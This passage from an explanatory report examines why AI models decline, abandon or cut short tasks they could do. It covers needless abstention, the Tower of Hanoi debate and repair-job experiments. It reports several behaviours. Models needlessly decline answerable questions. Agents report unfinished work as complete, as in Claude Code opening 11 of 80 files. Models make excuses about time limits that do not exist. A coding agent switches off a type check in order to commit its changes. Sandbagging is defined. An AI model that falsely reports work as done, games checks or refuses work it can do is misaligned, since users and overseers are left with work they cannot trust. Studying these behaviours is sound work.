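| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 167 | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 188 | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 132 | 8% | 31% |

Of the five models, only GPT-5.2 asked too many questions more often than too few. However, the table leaves out trials in which the agent asked nothing, so it understates the failure to ask. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, asked no questions in the programming tasks. Every task was also missing necessary information, and the agents knew they could ask, so the over-clarification rates don't measure how often models ask needless questions when a task is complete. GPT-5.2 might ask far less on a complete task if it weren't told it could ask.

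The researchers' method of sorting tasks gives a better measure of how often models ask for information they could infer. They ran agents on each incomplete task with no user to question, and called the task "benign" if the agents reliably succeeded anyway, since they could evidently infer what was missing. In the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 58% of its trials on benign tasks, compared with 74% on tasks where agents always failed without the missing information. Yet with no user to ask, it had completed about nine in ten of the benign tasks at least once in three tries. The comparison rests on only 15 benign tasks, but it suggests that GPT-5.2's decision to ask depended loosely on whether it needed to.

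One of the office tasks, a calculation, shows how hard it can be to distinguish necessary questions from needless ones. In the original version, the agent must calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a salary file, then create a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The incomplete version omits the instruction to calculate earnings but keeps the column headings. According to Pu and colleagues, the agent should ask what calculation to perform. But most bookkeepers would probably work that out from the heading "Total Earnings", and under the judge's definitions the question could count as asking for inferable information.

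How often models asked also depended on the instructions. In 300 trials on the tool-use tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions under the standard prompt, 266 when the prompt described a user waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a very busy user. Being able to ask raised its average progress on the tasks by 23.3 percentage points under the standard prompt but by only 16.7 with the busy user, so some of the questions it dropped must have been useful.

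### A justified objection marked as a refusal

The studies so far assume that the researchers know which problems are complete. Herambourg and colleagues wrongly treated an ORCA question about the stress concentration factor of a metal composite as complete. They expected the answer 1.3924, so they marked ChatGPT-5's reply of "not determinable" as a refusal.

The formula behind the expected answer appears in Omni Calculator's *Stress Concentration Factor Calculator*, on the website that supplied the benchmark's answers:

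K = 1 + √(2(√(Ex/Ey) − νxy) + Ex/Gxy)

Here Ex and Ey are the material's stiffness along two perpendicular directions, x and y, and Gxy is its resistance to shearing. Poisson's ratio, νxy, measures how much the material narrows along y as it stretches along x. The prompt gives Ex = 78 MPa, Ey = 132 MPa, Gxy = 112 MPa and a Poisson's ratio of 1.04. The calculation runs as follows:

- √(78/132) = 0.7687
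- 2 × (0.7687 − 1.04) = −0.5426
- 78/112 = 0.6964
- K = 1 + √(−0.5426 + 0.6964) = 1 + √0.1538 = 1.3922

The formula gives about 1.392, but not exactly the expected 1.3924, which results from rounding the number under the last root to 0.154 before taking the root. Because the scoring required an exact match, a model that picked the intended formula and calculated it perfectly would also have been marked wrong.

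The larger problem is that the prompt mentions no hole, but the formula describes a plate with a circular hole. We can check this using a material with the same properties in every direction, for which Ex and Ey are equal and Gxy is Ex/(2(1 + ν)). The terms under the root then become 2(1 − ν) + 2(1 + ν) = 4, so K is 3 for any value of ν. *A Unified Interpretation of Stress in Molecular Systems* (2010) notes in a worked example that 3 is the standard result for a circular hole in such a plate.

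Omni Calculator also lists a formula for the stress concentration factor of an elliptical hole, 1 + 2a/b, where a and b are the hole's length and width. A hole three times as long as it is wide would have a factor of 7. The factor therefore depends on the part's shape and cannot be determined from the material's properties alone.

The prompt's Poisson's ratio of 1.04 is also a problem. Most materials have a value between 0 and 0.5. Materials with different stiffness in different directions can exceed 0.5, but νxy² must stay below Ex/Ey. Otherwise, pulling the material in both directions at once, with the right balance of forces, would release energy instead of storing it. Here Ex/Ey is 0.59 and νxy² is 1.08, so no stable material can have these properties.

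The prompt does not specify which direction its Poisson's ratio refers to, and one reading makes the numbers valid. If 1.04 is the narrowing along x when the material stretches along y, the value to use in the formula is 1.04 × 78/132, or about 0.61. Its square is 0.38, which is within the limit. K is then about 2.00 if the pull is along x and about 2.30 if it is along y, but the prompt does not specify the direction of the load either.

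An answer of 1.3924 thus requires a circular hole that the prompt leaves out and a material that cannot exist. "Not determinable" was correct, so the reply was a justified abstention. ChatGPT-5 may not deserve much credit for it, though, because the printed reply gives no reason. The model may have noticed the missing hole, or it may just not have found the formula. A more useful reply would have pointed out that the factor depends on the part's shape and asked about the hole. That reply would still have scored zero under the benchmark's rules, and a grader could easily have classed it as a needless question.

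Herambourg and colleagues print only this refusal in full, out of about seven among the 2,500 replies. Excluding it lowers the refusal rate only from 0.28% to 0.24%, but leaves readers no example to check.

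## How can one tell whether the model could have done the task?

To find out whether a model could have done a task it declined, one has to get it to try. The table lists five ways to do this in order of strength, from repeating the prompt to retraining the model.

| Test | What a right answer proves | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the prompt | The model can do the task exactly as the user gave it | It may decline every time and still have the ability |
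| Reword the prompt | The model has the ability, but the wording affects whether it tries | Some other wording might work |
| Force an attempt | The model can produce the answer, unless it guessed | It may have guessed in haste, or needed more working or a tool |
| Split the task into parts | The model can do each part | It may have misunderstood one part and be fine on the rest |
| Train on similar tasks | The model can do the task now | The training may have been too short or badly designed |

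The model has more help further down the table, so a failure there is stronger evidence of inability, and a success is weaker evidence about the model that the user dealt with.

### Repeating and rewording

Asking a model the same question again can fail to reveal an ability, because models often decline again. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models 1,000 logic questions. Each question had premises and a conclusion, and the right answer was always "true" or "false". When the prompt also offered "Unknown" as an answer, the models chose it for 34.5% of the questions on average.

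The researchers then ran the declined questions three more times. The models chose "Unknown" all three times for 66.1% of them, compared with the 8.2% expected if each choice were an independent draw. Repetition therefore produced an answer, right or wrong, for only about a third of the questions.

Rewording the "Unknown" option had little effect. Models chose "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" about as often. Even replacing it with a random word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the rate by at most 6.2 percentage points. One model wrote that it would pick "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty".

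Other changes of wording can greatly affect how often a model abstains. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small downloadable models on trivia questions. The prompt gave one point for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and 0.75 points for abstaining, so a model should have answered only if it was more than 75% sure. The models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%.

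The models were probably not weighing their chance of being right against the reward for abstaining. With the extra line in place, raising that reward from 0.5 to 0.9 points changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. When the prompt told them never to abstain, the models answered between 35% and 61% of the questions correctly, so under the "I abstain" format they must have withheld many answers they could have gotten right.

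### How the answer format changes the rate

The layout of a test can also change how often models decline. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) combined the answer options of several questions about the same passage into one long list. They call this answer pooling and use it mainly to stop models from finding the answer by ruling out a few weak options.

The abstention test used groups of five questions, with two of the five correct answers deleted from the answer list. The model could write "none" for any question whose answer was missing. For comparison, models also received the same questions as ordinary multiple-choice items with "none of these" as an option. The table shows how often models declined questions whose correct answer was listed, and how often they answered questions whose correct answer was missing.

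| Model | Declined answerable: pooled list | Declined answerable: printed "none" | Answered unanswerable: pooled list | Answered unanswerable: printed "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20.3% | 18.0% | 16.7% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 14.4% | 27.0% | 27.8% | 12.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.6% | 13.1% | 87.7% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 18.9% | 99.8% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.2% | 26.8% | 94.5% | 38.0% |
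| Average of all 11 models | 5.7% | 16.5% | 76.3% | 38.5% |

All of the 11 models except Gemini 3.8 Flash needlessly declined more often with the printed option. Qwen3-8B went from never declining an answerable question to declining almost one in five. The printed option may not explain all of the difference, because the pooled list was also much longer and covered five questions at once. Either way, Eltahir and colleagues conclude that researchers should always report the format along with the rate.

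Needless abstention seems less common when models reply in their own words. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions in *AbstentionBench* and found that when models abstained, they were usually right to do so. Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how often models decline in ordinary use, because chatbot users rarely offer "none of these" as an option.

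The highest rate of needless abstention comes from multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of the questions that had a valid answer, although it was also the most accurate of the eight models. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on only 1.1% of all questions. Astra's abstention rate alone doesn't show how many of the withheld answers it knew.

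### The recoverable share

One can test whether a model could have done a task it declined by telling it to answer anyway. The *recoverable share* is the fraction of declined tasks that the model then answers correctly.

In a hypothetical case, a model receives 200 solvable problems, attempts 160 and declines 40. When forced to attempt those 40, it gets 26 right.

- Avoidance rate: 40/200 = 20%
- Recoverable share: 26/40 = 65%
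- Score lost to avoidance: 26/200 = 13 percentage points

The score lost is the avoidance rate multiplied by the recoverable share. A model can therefore decline often and lose little of its score if it would have got most of the declined problems wrong.

We also need to know how well the model does on the problems it attempts. If it gets 152 of the 160 right (95%), the problems it declined were harder for it, so its refusals gave some information about what it could do. If it gets 104 right (65%), it did no better on these than on the 40 it declined, so its refusals were no more informative than a random choice.

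Lucky guesses also inflate the recoverable share. Suppose that the model knows the answer to a fraction k of the declined problems and guesses the rest, with a chance g of being right. The recoverable share r is then k + (1 − k)g, which gives:

k = (r − g)/(1 − g)

On true-or-false questions, the chance of guessing correctly, g, is 0.5, so a recoverable share of 65% means that the model knew only 30% of the answers. With four options, the same share means that it knew about 53%. Calculations are well suited to forced attempts because g is close to zero for an answer such as a bank balance to the nearest cent, so no correction is needed.

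Ling and colleagues forced the models to attempt the questions they had declined by removing the "Unknown" option. The models got about 66% right, and the researchers conclude that the refusals reflected a bias and not an inability. Correcting for guesses suggests that the models knew the answer to only about 32% of those questions. The published rates also imply that the models got about 91% right on the questions they had chosen to answer, so the questions they declined were harder on the whole but included a substantial minority that they could do.

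The models' written reasoning is a less reliable sign of ability. A classifier judged that the reasoning reached the right answer on 40.6% of the declined questions and a wrong one on 37.4%.

### Declining when a wrong answer costs nothing

Some tests are scored so that a model gains nothing by declining. In one informal experiment, several chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, received 20 very hard mathematics puzzles written by another model. A right answer earned one point and a wrong answer earned nothing. In one version, the chatbots could also skip up to ten puzzles for zero points. A guess could raise the score but not lower it, so the best strategy was to attempt every puzzle.

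The chatbots typically skipped two or three of the 20 puzzles, but attempted all of them when skipping wasn't allowed. They skipped more when they were given the puzzles one at a time and shown the correct answer after each. A base version of Llama, which had not been through post-training, skipped none.

The experimenter took the attempts as proof that the chatbots could answer the puzzles. But an attempt can be wrong, and the write-up gives no accuracy figures for the skipped puzzles or exact skip rates for each model. The chatbots may also have skipped puzzles because tests that allow skipping often penalize wrong answers. The experimenter rejected this explanation, partly because base Llama didn't skip. That is weak evidence, because a base model is trained only to continue text and may not have followed the rules at all.

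A much larger study of trivia questions has the missing figures. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, gave models 14,267 questions about little-known facts. In one version of the prompt, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer cost nothing and abstaining earned no reward. If a model answered "I don't know", it then had to give its best guess. GPT-5 mini declined 12.2% of the questions and GPT-4o mini declined 30.2%. (An appendix gives the identifier of the first model as GPT-5.5, so it may have been a different one.)

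The published rates imply that GPT-5 mini's guesses were right for about 12% of the questions it declined, and GPT-4o mini's for about 11%. Both models were right about half the time on the questions they answered. Declining therefore lowered their scores by only about 1.5 and 3.3 percentage points, respectively. Declining went against the logic of the scoring rule, but the prompt also included an instruction to say "I don't know" if they truly didn't know, and they mostly followed that instruction sensibly.

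Models trained to decline show the same pattern when they are forced to attempt the task. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), a version of Qwen3-8B answered questions using documents it had searched for. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) blocked the words that a trained model used to begin its refusals, so it had to attempt every programming task.

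| Task | Model | Right on declined tasks when forced | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | Three commercial models | 66% (50% by guessing) | 91% of tasks answered |
| Trivia | GPT-5 mini | 12% | 50% of tasks answered |
| Trivia | GPT-4o mini | 11% | 50% of tasks answered |
| Questions about documents | Trained Qwen3-8B | 11% | 54% of tasks answered |
| Programming | Trained solver | 1% | 15% of all tasks |

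Except on the logic questions, these models mostly declined tasks they would have failed. None of the tasks is an everyday calculation, and the trivia results may not apply to such calculations. A model that declines a sum may well get it right if it writes out the steps, but it can't work out a singer's birthplace that it doesn't know.

### Smaller parts and further training

When a forced attempt fails, a tester can look for the step where the model goes wrong. The savings question from earlier has three parts: the weekly growth factor, the number of weeks and the final balance. A model that gets 1.00096 and 78 but not $53,892.27 can set up the problem but has trouble computing the power. GPT-6-Luna's results on the mechanical limits were similar, since it could often find the limit alone while declining the full problem.

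Success on every part doesn't prove that the model could have done the whole task. By splitting the task up, the tester has supplied the plan, and planning may be the difficult part. Small error rates also compound over many steps. If a model worked through the 78 weeks one at a time and got each multiplication right 99% of the time, it would get all 78 right only about 46% of the time (0.99^78), assuming independent errors.

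Further training can show whether a model can learn the task, but it may teach the skill being tested. A few examples that show only the form of the answer are unlikely to teach arithmetic, so a sudden improvement after them would suggest that the model already had the ability. If the model improved after training on thousands of worked solutions, it would be unclear whether it already had the ability or learned it from them.

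The closest evidence comes from *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which uses MATH, a collection of competition problems, to compare versions of a model trained with different penalties for wrong answers. In training, one version gained a point for each right answer and lost a point for each wrong one. A version trained without any penalty solved a third of the problems that this version declined to answer.

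The version of the model trained with a ten-point penalty declined about a third of the problems. The version trained without a penalty solved 75.2% of those, or about a quarter of the whole test. Because the two versions were trained differently, this shows that the model could have learned to solve those problems, but not that the version trained with the penalty could solve them. Forcing that version to attempt them would give more direct evidence.

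### Can a model predict its own success?

If models could accurately predict which tasks they can do, their claims of inability would need less checking. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could do from those they couldn't.

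In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine jobs in a row, chosen so that the model could do about half of them. The model earned a dollar for each accepted job it did successfully and lost a dollar for each one it failed. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many jobs.

Some models learned from failure to decline more. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the jobs, which is the ideal rate, and its profits rose. But it had become no better at telling which jobs it could do, so it must have turned down some that it would have completed. An overall rate of declining can therefore look right even when the individual decisions are poor. (The researchers had switched off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before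 making its estimate.)

More recent models are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on tasks that involve typing commands into a terminal. On the easier of two test sets, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder set, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. Overconfidence would normally lead a model to attempt too much, so it doesn't explain why a model would decline a calculation it can do.

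Asking the model to rate its own ability and the effort the task needs may help show whether it could have done the task. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of 12 models and 38 tasks, finds that these ratings predict success better than the models' stated confidence does.

A model may also have no special insight into itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would behave in various ways. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation between prediction and behavior was 0.24, where 1 would be perfect. When they saw a record of their own past behavior, the correlation was 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when it predicted other models' behavior from the same records. Past results are thus a better guide than a model's own description of itself, at least for behavior in general.

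Models' explanations for declining are no more reliable. Ling and colleagues asked their three models whether they had chosen "Unknown" because they were unable to answer or because the question was unanswerable. In at least 94.6% of cases, the models answered that the question was unanswerable, although every question had an answer.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, differs from avoidance. A sandbagging model attempts the task but gives a worse answer than it could, for instance to get a low score on a safety test. The reply looks like an ordinary mistake and counts as an attempt, so it doesn't affect the avoidance rate, and telling the model to answer anyway reveals nothing. Sandbagging also implies a purpose, which avoidance does not. Barkan and colleagues point out that to hit a chosen score, a model must accurately predict which questions it can solve. An overconfident model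 would score below its target, and they expect the shortfall in current models to be large enough to detect.

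## What happens when the calculation is long?

A model can also avoid a long calculation by starting it and stopping early. This is hard to distinguish from a failed attempt, because small mistakes build up over a long task and can make a model fail even when it tries to finish. In June 2025, a paper from Apple set off a public argument about whether models had stopped early or had tried to finish and failed.

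### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The largest disc can move across only when all the others are on the middle peg, and those others must then move again to end up on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves for n discs, then:

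T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1

In the Tower of Hanoi, five discs take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. Each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the solution, but a simple rule still determines every move. The puzzle therefore mainly tests whether a model can keep going without a mistake.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 tries at each size and had to write out every move without running a program. The researchers' software checked the moves in order and marked the whole answer wrong if any move was illegal.

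The models solved small towers reliably, began to fail at seven or eight discs, and solved almost none of the larger towers. They wrote more intermediate reasoning as the towers grew, but near the point of failure they began to write less, even though most were still far below their limit of 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help.

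Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models are poor at exact computation and do not reliably follow a procedure. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus took the result as further evidence that language models fail on problems unlike those in their training data. He acknowledged that many people also fail with eight discs.

### Did the models fail or decline?

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the models understood the puzzle but had cut their answers short. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The main evidence was a model's reply, posted by someone who had repeated the experiment: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

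Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs were correct, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. A correct program shows that a model can state the method, which it may have learned from textbooks, but not that it could have written out thousands of moves without a mistake.

The length limit cannot explain the failures at eight discs. The table uses Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, and the last column comes from Apple's revised paper.

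| Discs | Moves needed | Tokens needed | Typical first wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | About move 40 to 50 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | About move 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Sometimes before move 50 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Not in the revised paper |

Only the solution for a tower of 13 or more discs would exceed 64,000 tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the puzzle with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No reply reached that limit, and the paper likewise concludes that the limit was not the main cause of failure. Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before the limit and takes this as a sign that they chose to stop early.

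The wrong moves are the best evidence against that explanation, because a model that makes an illegal move at step 100 and carries on has attempted the puzzle and failed. Shojaee and colleagues left out replies that did not follow the requested format, so an open refusal with no list of moves probably never entered their accuracy figures. They don't say how many replies they removed, so we can't tell from the paper how often models declined.

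Some of Apple's other findings fit either explanation. Supplying the method would not help a model that already knew it, whether the model was declining the task or making slips. The drop in written reasoning could mean the models gave up or that they settled early on a wrong solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave shorter, incomplete answers beyond a certain problem size. It suggests that the model abandons tasks it predicts it cannot finish, but a short answer alone is not evidence that the model made such a prediction.

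One result suggests that a task's size affected how well models carried out each step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made a mistake before move 50 with 12 discs, but got past move 100 with 10. If every move had the same chance of being wrong, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both. With so few tries, though, the difference may be due to chance.

Lawsen found a clearer flaw in another of Apple's puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, so a model that correctly pointed this out would have scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues later removed those cases, but noted that the models already failed with three pairs, a case that takes only 11 moves.

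### A thousand French numbers

A month after Apple's paper, Goedecke's *The refusal problem in large language models* used a simpler test to argue that models were declining long problems. The task for GPT-4o was to list every whole number from 0 to 1,000 with its French name and the number of letters in that name, as in "5 - cinq - 4". The model either objected that this was too much output or gave only a sample. But it produced ten or twenty lines at a time without objecting, and it reached 1,000 in blocks of twenty when the user kept replying "continue". Goedecke concluded that Apple had mistaken a refusal to solve the problem for an inability to solve it.

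The test is good evidence that GPT-4o could produce each block, since the word "continue" gives no help with French. It also shows that a long text in the conversation did not stop the model, which wrote the last block after nearly a thousand earlier lines.

Goedecke does not say whether a thousand lines would fit within GPT-4o's maximum reply length, so the model may have been unable to produce the whole list in one reply. The post says that the model eventually gives the right data, but includes no count of errors.

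The comparison with Apple's puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, is weaker still, because a mistake in one French number doesn't affect the others, while one wrong move in the puzzle makes the whole solution wrong. If a model got one step in a thousand wrong, its French list would contain about one bad line, but it would complete a ten-disc tower without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.999^1023).

*LEAD* (2026) describes a method for the Tower of Hanoi in which each prompt contains only the current position and the model returns the next move. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used single-move prompts on a tower of 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Such methods both avoid the long reply and stop the model's own earlier text from affecting later moves, so their success also doesn't show whether the reply's length or the earlier text had caused the trouble.

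### How errors build up

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested errors of this kind on an actual calculation. They gave models a list of common words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. The models then received words from the list one at a time and had to keep a running total of their numbers. Each step only required looking up a number and adding it, so the models didn't need to plan.

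Nearly all the models got the first addition right. Without written reasoning, however, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the total within 15 additions. The models also became less accurate on individual steps as they went on, partly because of their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers put more wrong totals into the earlier conversation, the models did worse on later steps.

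Reasoning models did not have this problem. By September 2025, GPT-5 could work through more than 2,100 simple steps in a single reply, and Claude 4 Sonnet could work through 432. GPT-5 would therefore attempt a calculation of two thousand steps, but it only had to report a total, so the result doesn't show that it would have printed two thousand lines.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation of Apple's result that involves no declining. They suggest that small inaccuracies in how a model weighs the earlier text add up over a long task, and that the output goes wrong once the total passes a threshold. In one simple case of their formula, accuracy depends on the task's length c and a noise level r:

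accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table compares this with a model that has the same chance of error at every step. Both columns assume 50% accuracy at 100 steps.

| Steps | Same chance of error at each step | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

When small errors build up steadily over a long calculation, accuracy stays near 100% for a while and then drops quickly, which can look like a sudden collapse.

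Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Their Tower of Hanoi prompt gave an explicit rule for choosing each move, but accuracy still fell as the formula predicted. The formula also fitted the results for multiplying 7,869 by longer and longer numbers. It did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition, possibly because the model used different methods for different lengths, but it did fit once the prompt specified a single method.

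Accuracy figures count a list of moves that stops short the same as one that contains a wrong move, so a good fit does not rule out that the model declined to finish. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to check whether the moves were all correct up to the point where the list ended.

### Open refusal and silent omission

When a model stops a long calculation early, it may tell the user that it has not done the work (an *open refusal*), or it may leave out part of the work and present the rest as complete (a *silent omission*). For example, a full repayment table for a 30-year loan needs 360 monthly rows. A model asked for this table might say that it has not produced it, or it might give only some of the rows and present them as the full table.

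| Invented reply | What happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| "That table would be too long to include here." | Open refusal | Read the reply |
| 12 rows, then "the pattern continues" | Openly partial answer | Read the reply |
| 60 rows under the heading "Complete schedule" | Silent omission | Count the rows |
| 212 rows, ending in the middle of a number | Imposed stop | See whether the reply hit its length limit |
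| 360 rows, wrong from row 90 onwards | Failed attempt | Recalculate the rows |

If the model had a fair chance of completing the table, it is avoiding the task whether it refuses openly, gives an answer it says is partial, or leaves out entries without saying so. Silent omissions are the most harmful because the user has no reason to ask again.

Some replies combine a mistake with a false claim to have finished. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B tried to solve a seven-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 127 moves. It made an illegal move at step 23, continued for another 40 steps, and then said all the discs were on the final peg.

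When a limit forces a model to stop, the stop can be mistaken for avoidance. *K-Bench* (2026) tested agents on real scientific requests. Of 1,602 runs, 224 ended because the agent had filled its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Nearly all the runs that ended abruptly came from two models, and none of those runs succeeded. Of the 1,354 runs that ended normally, only 47.4% reached what the benchmark calls majority success, so a normal ending does not prove that the agent finished the work.

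### Quitting a long repair job

The clearest measurements of early stopping come from code repair rather than calculation. In an August 2026 experiment, Qwen-3-Coder-30B, a downloadable programming model, worked as an agent on a small Python package. It was told to set up an automatic check for type errors (mismatches between kinds of data), fix any errors that came up, and commit the changes (save them to the project's history) after they passed the check.

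The experimenters varied the number of errors already in the code and ran the model 100 times at each level:

| Errors to fix | Runs that quit | Quit without any edits | Median step at which it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 (2% of those that quit) | 56 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 (78%) | 20 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 (93%) | 17 |

The model quit in only moderately more runs with 258 errors than with 10, but it quit at a much earlier stage. It nearly always tried some repairs first when there were 10 errors, whereas with 258 it usually set up the check, saw the list of errors and stopped.

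In some of these runs, the model mentioned the errors but presented the job as done instead of openly refusing. In one, the check blocked the commit because of the 258 errors, and the model reported this as proof that the check worked. In another, it claimed that fixing the existing errors was not part of the task, although the prompt had asked for it.

The experimenters then added a note about grading to the 258-error task. Without a note, the model had begun a repair and verified it with the checking program in 2 of 100 runs. A note promising credit only for a complete repair had little effect (1 of 100), but a note promising credit in proportion to the errors fixed raised the figure to 41 of 100.

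None of the 41 runs completed the repair. One scored 99.6% because the checker reported only one remaining error. But that was a syntax error, which normally makes this checker stop before it examines the rest of the code. According to the model's output, other errors remained, so the true score was probably much lower.

It is also unclear how many of the 258-error runs count as task avoidance. Each run was capped at 100 steps, and the experimenters say a full repair would not fit within that limit. The model usually quit around step 17, so the cap did not force it to stop, but it may not have had a fair chance of finishing. Even with only 10 errors, it completed the task honestly in just 15 of 100 runs. In another 25, it got around the check to commit its changes, for example by switching the check off.

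The experiment tested only one model. It was not a reasoning model, so it left no written reasoning to suggest why it stopped. A stronger model might continue for longer. In a repair job, each error fixed is useful in itself. An unfinished calculation may have no value if the goal is a single total, though half a repayment table is still of some use.

### Agents that report unfinished work as done

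Field reports from 2026 describe similar behavior in much stronger models. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) recounts a case that the computer scientist Stuart Russell described to Fortune. A user gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 80 files to check and fix. The agent reported that it had finished all 80, but it had opened only 11. The user discovered this silent omission only by looking at what the agent had done.

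The largest body of evidence is an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions. Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group at the chip maker AMD, published it in April 2026. According to Nolan, Laurenzo concluded that the tool had become "lazy", cutting its reasoning short, avoiding responsibility, and taking the easiest or fastest action instead of the best one. Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

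If that explanation is right, the product began to do less work because of changes its developer made, not because the tasks had become too hard. However, Nolan's summary gives no count of unfinished tasks, and some of the faults in the audit, such as choosing a quick fix, are poor attempts rather than avoidance.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, is a first-hand account of using Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on large projects. On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly failed to do everything and then claimed to have finished. For example, when asked to reproduce a published study and run further tests, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so, despite instructions to be thorough.

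The models tended to skip the harder parts of a task, especially those that a program could not easily check. When an automated reviewer pointed out a gap, they often made excuses, such as a time limit that did not exist. But when the user asked whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not, so asking is an easy way to uncover omissions.

One user noticed that Opus 4.5 often stopped when its context window was nearly full. Opus 4.6 has room for a million tokens, but its early stops usually began at around 500,000 to 700,000. Nearing the limit may therefore explain some of Opus 4.5's early stops, but it explains those of Opus 4.6 less well. These are one person's impressions of unusually difficult work, and the user says that ordinary programming probably produces fewer such cases.

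Nolan traces complaints about lazy models back to 2023, when they were about ChatGPT. A chatbot user can see that a section is missing and ask for it, but an agent may work alone for hours before anyone reads its report.

### Has the problem gone away?

Goedecke expected developers to solve the refusal problem fully, "probably by the end of the year" (2025). Goedecke reasoned that programming agents often need to produce long, repetitive output, so companies had a strong commercial motive to train models to do it.

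The forecast was wrong about the broad problem of models stopping before the work is done. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, December 2025) reported that a version of GPT-4 and a DeepSeek model frequently left out required sections or fell short of a requested length. The field reports on Claude are from 2026. For the narrower problem of long, repetitive lists, nobody seems to have published a rerun of the French-numbers test on newer models.

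The nearest substitute is a later study of the Tower of Hanoi and eight other puzzles by Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026). They called a wrong solution a "fail" and a reply with no complete or readable solution a "collapse". At the fourth level of difficulty on the Tower, every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed.

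GPT-5 Pro was one of the models that collapsed, although it had the best results of any model on a set of logic puzzles. A capable model that returns no complete list may have declined to write one, run out of tokens, or used the wrong format, and "collapse" covers all three.

The Redwood account is more cautious than Goedecke's forecast, and it covers cheating and exaggerated reports of success as well as early stopping. It gives about a 70% chance that these problems will be much smaller within a year, and about 45% that they will be almost gone. It is most confident of improvement on stopping early for no good reason, and expects similar problems to persist on work that even experts find hard to check. A long calculation is comparatively easy to check, since a program can count the rows and recompute each one.

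## How does avoidance differ from a safety refusal?

A safety refusal and an avoided calculation can consist of the same words, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". They differ in four ways:

| | Safety refusal | Avoided calculation |
|---|---|---|
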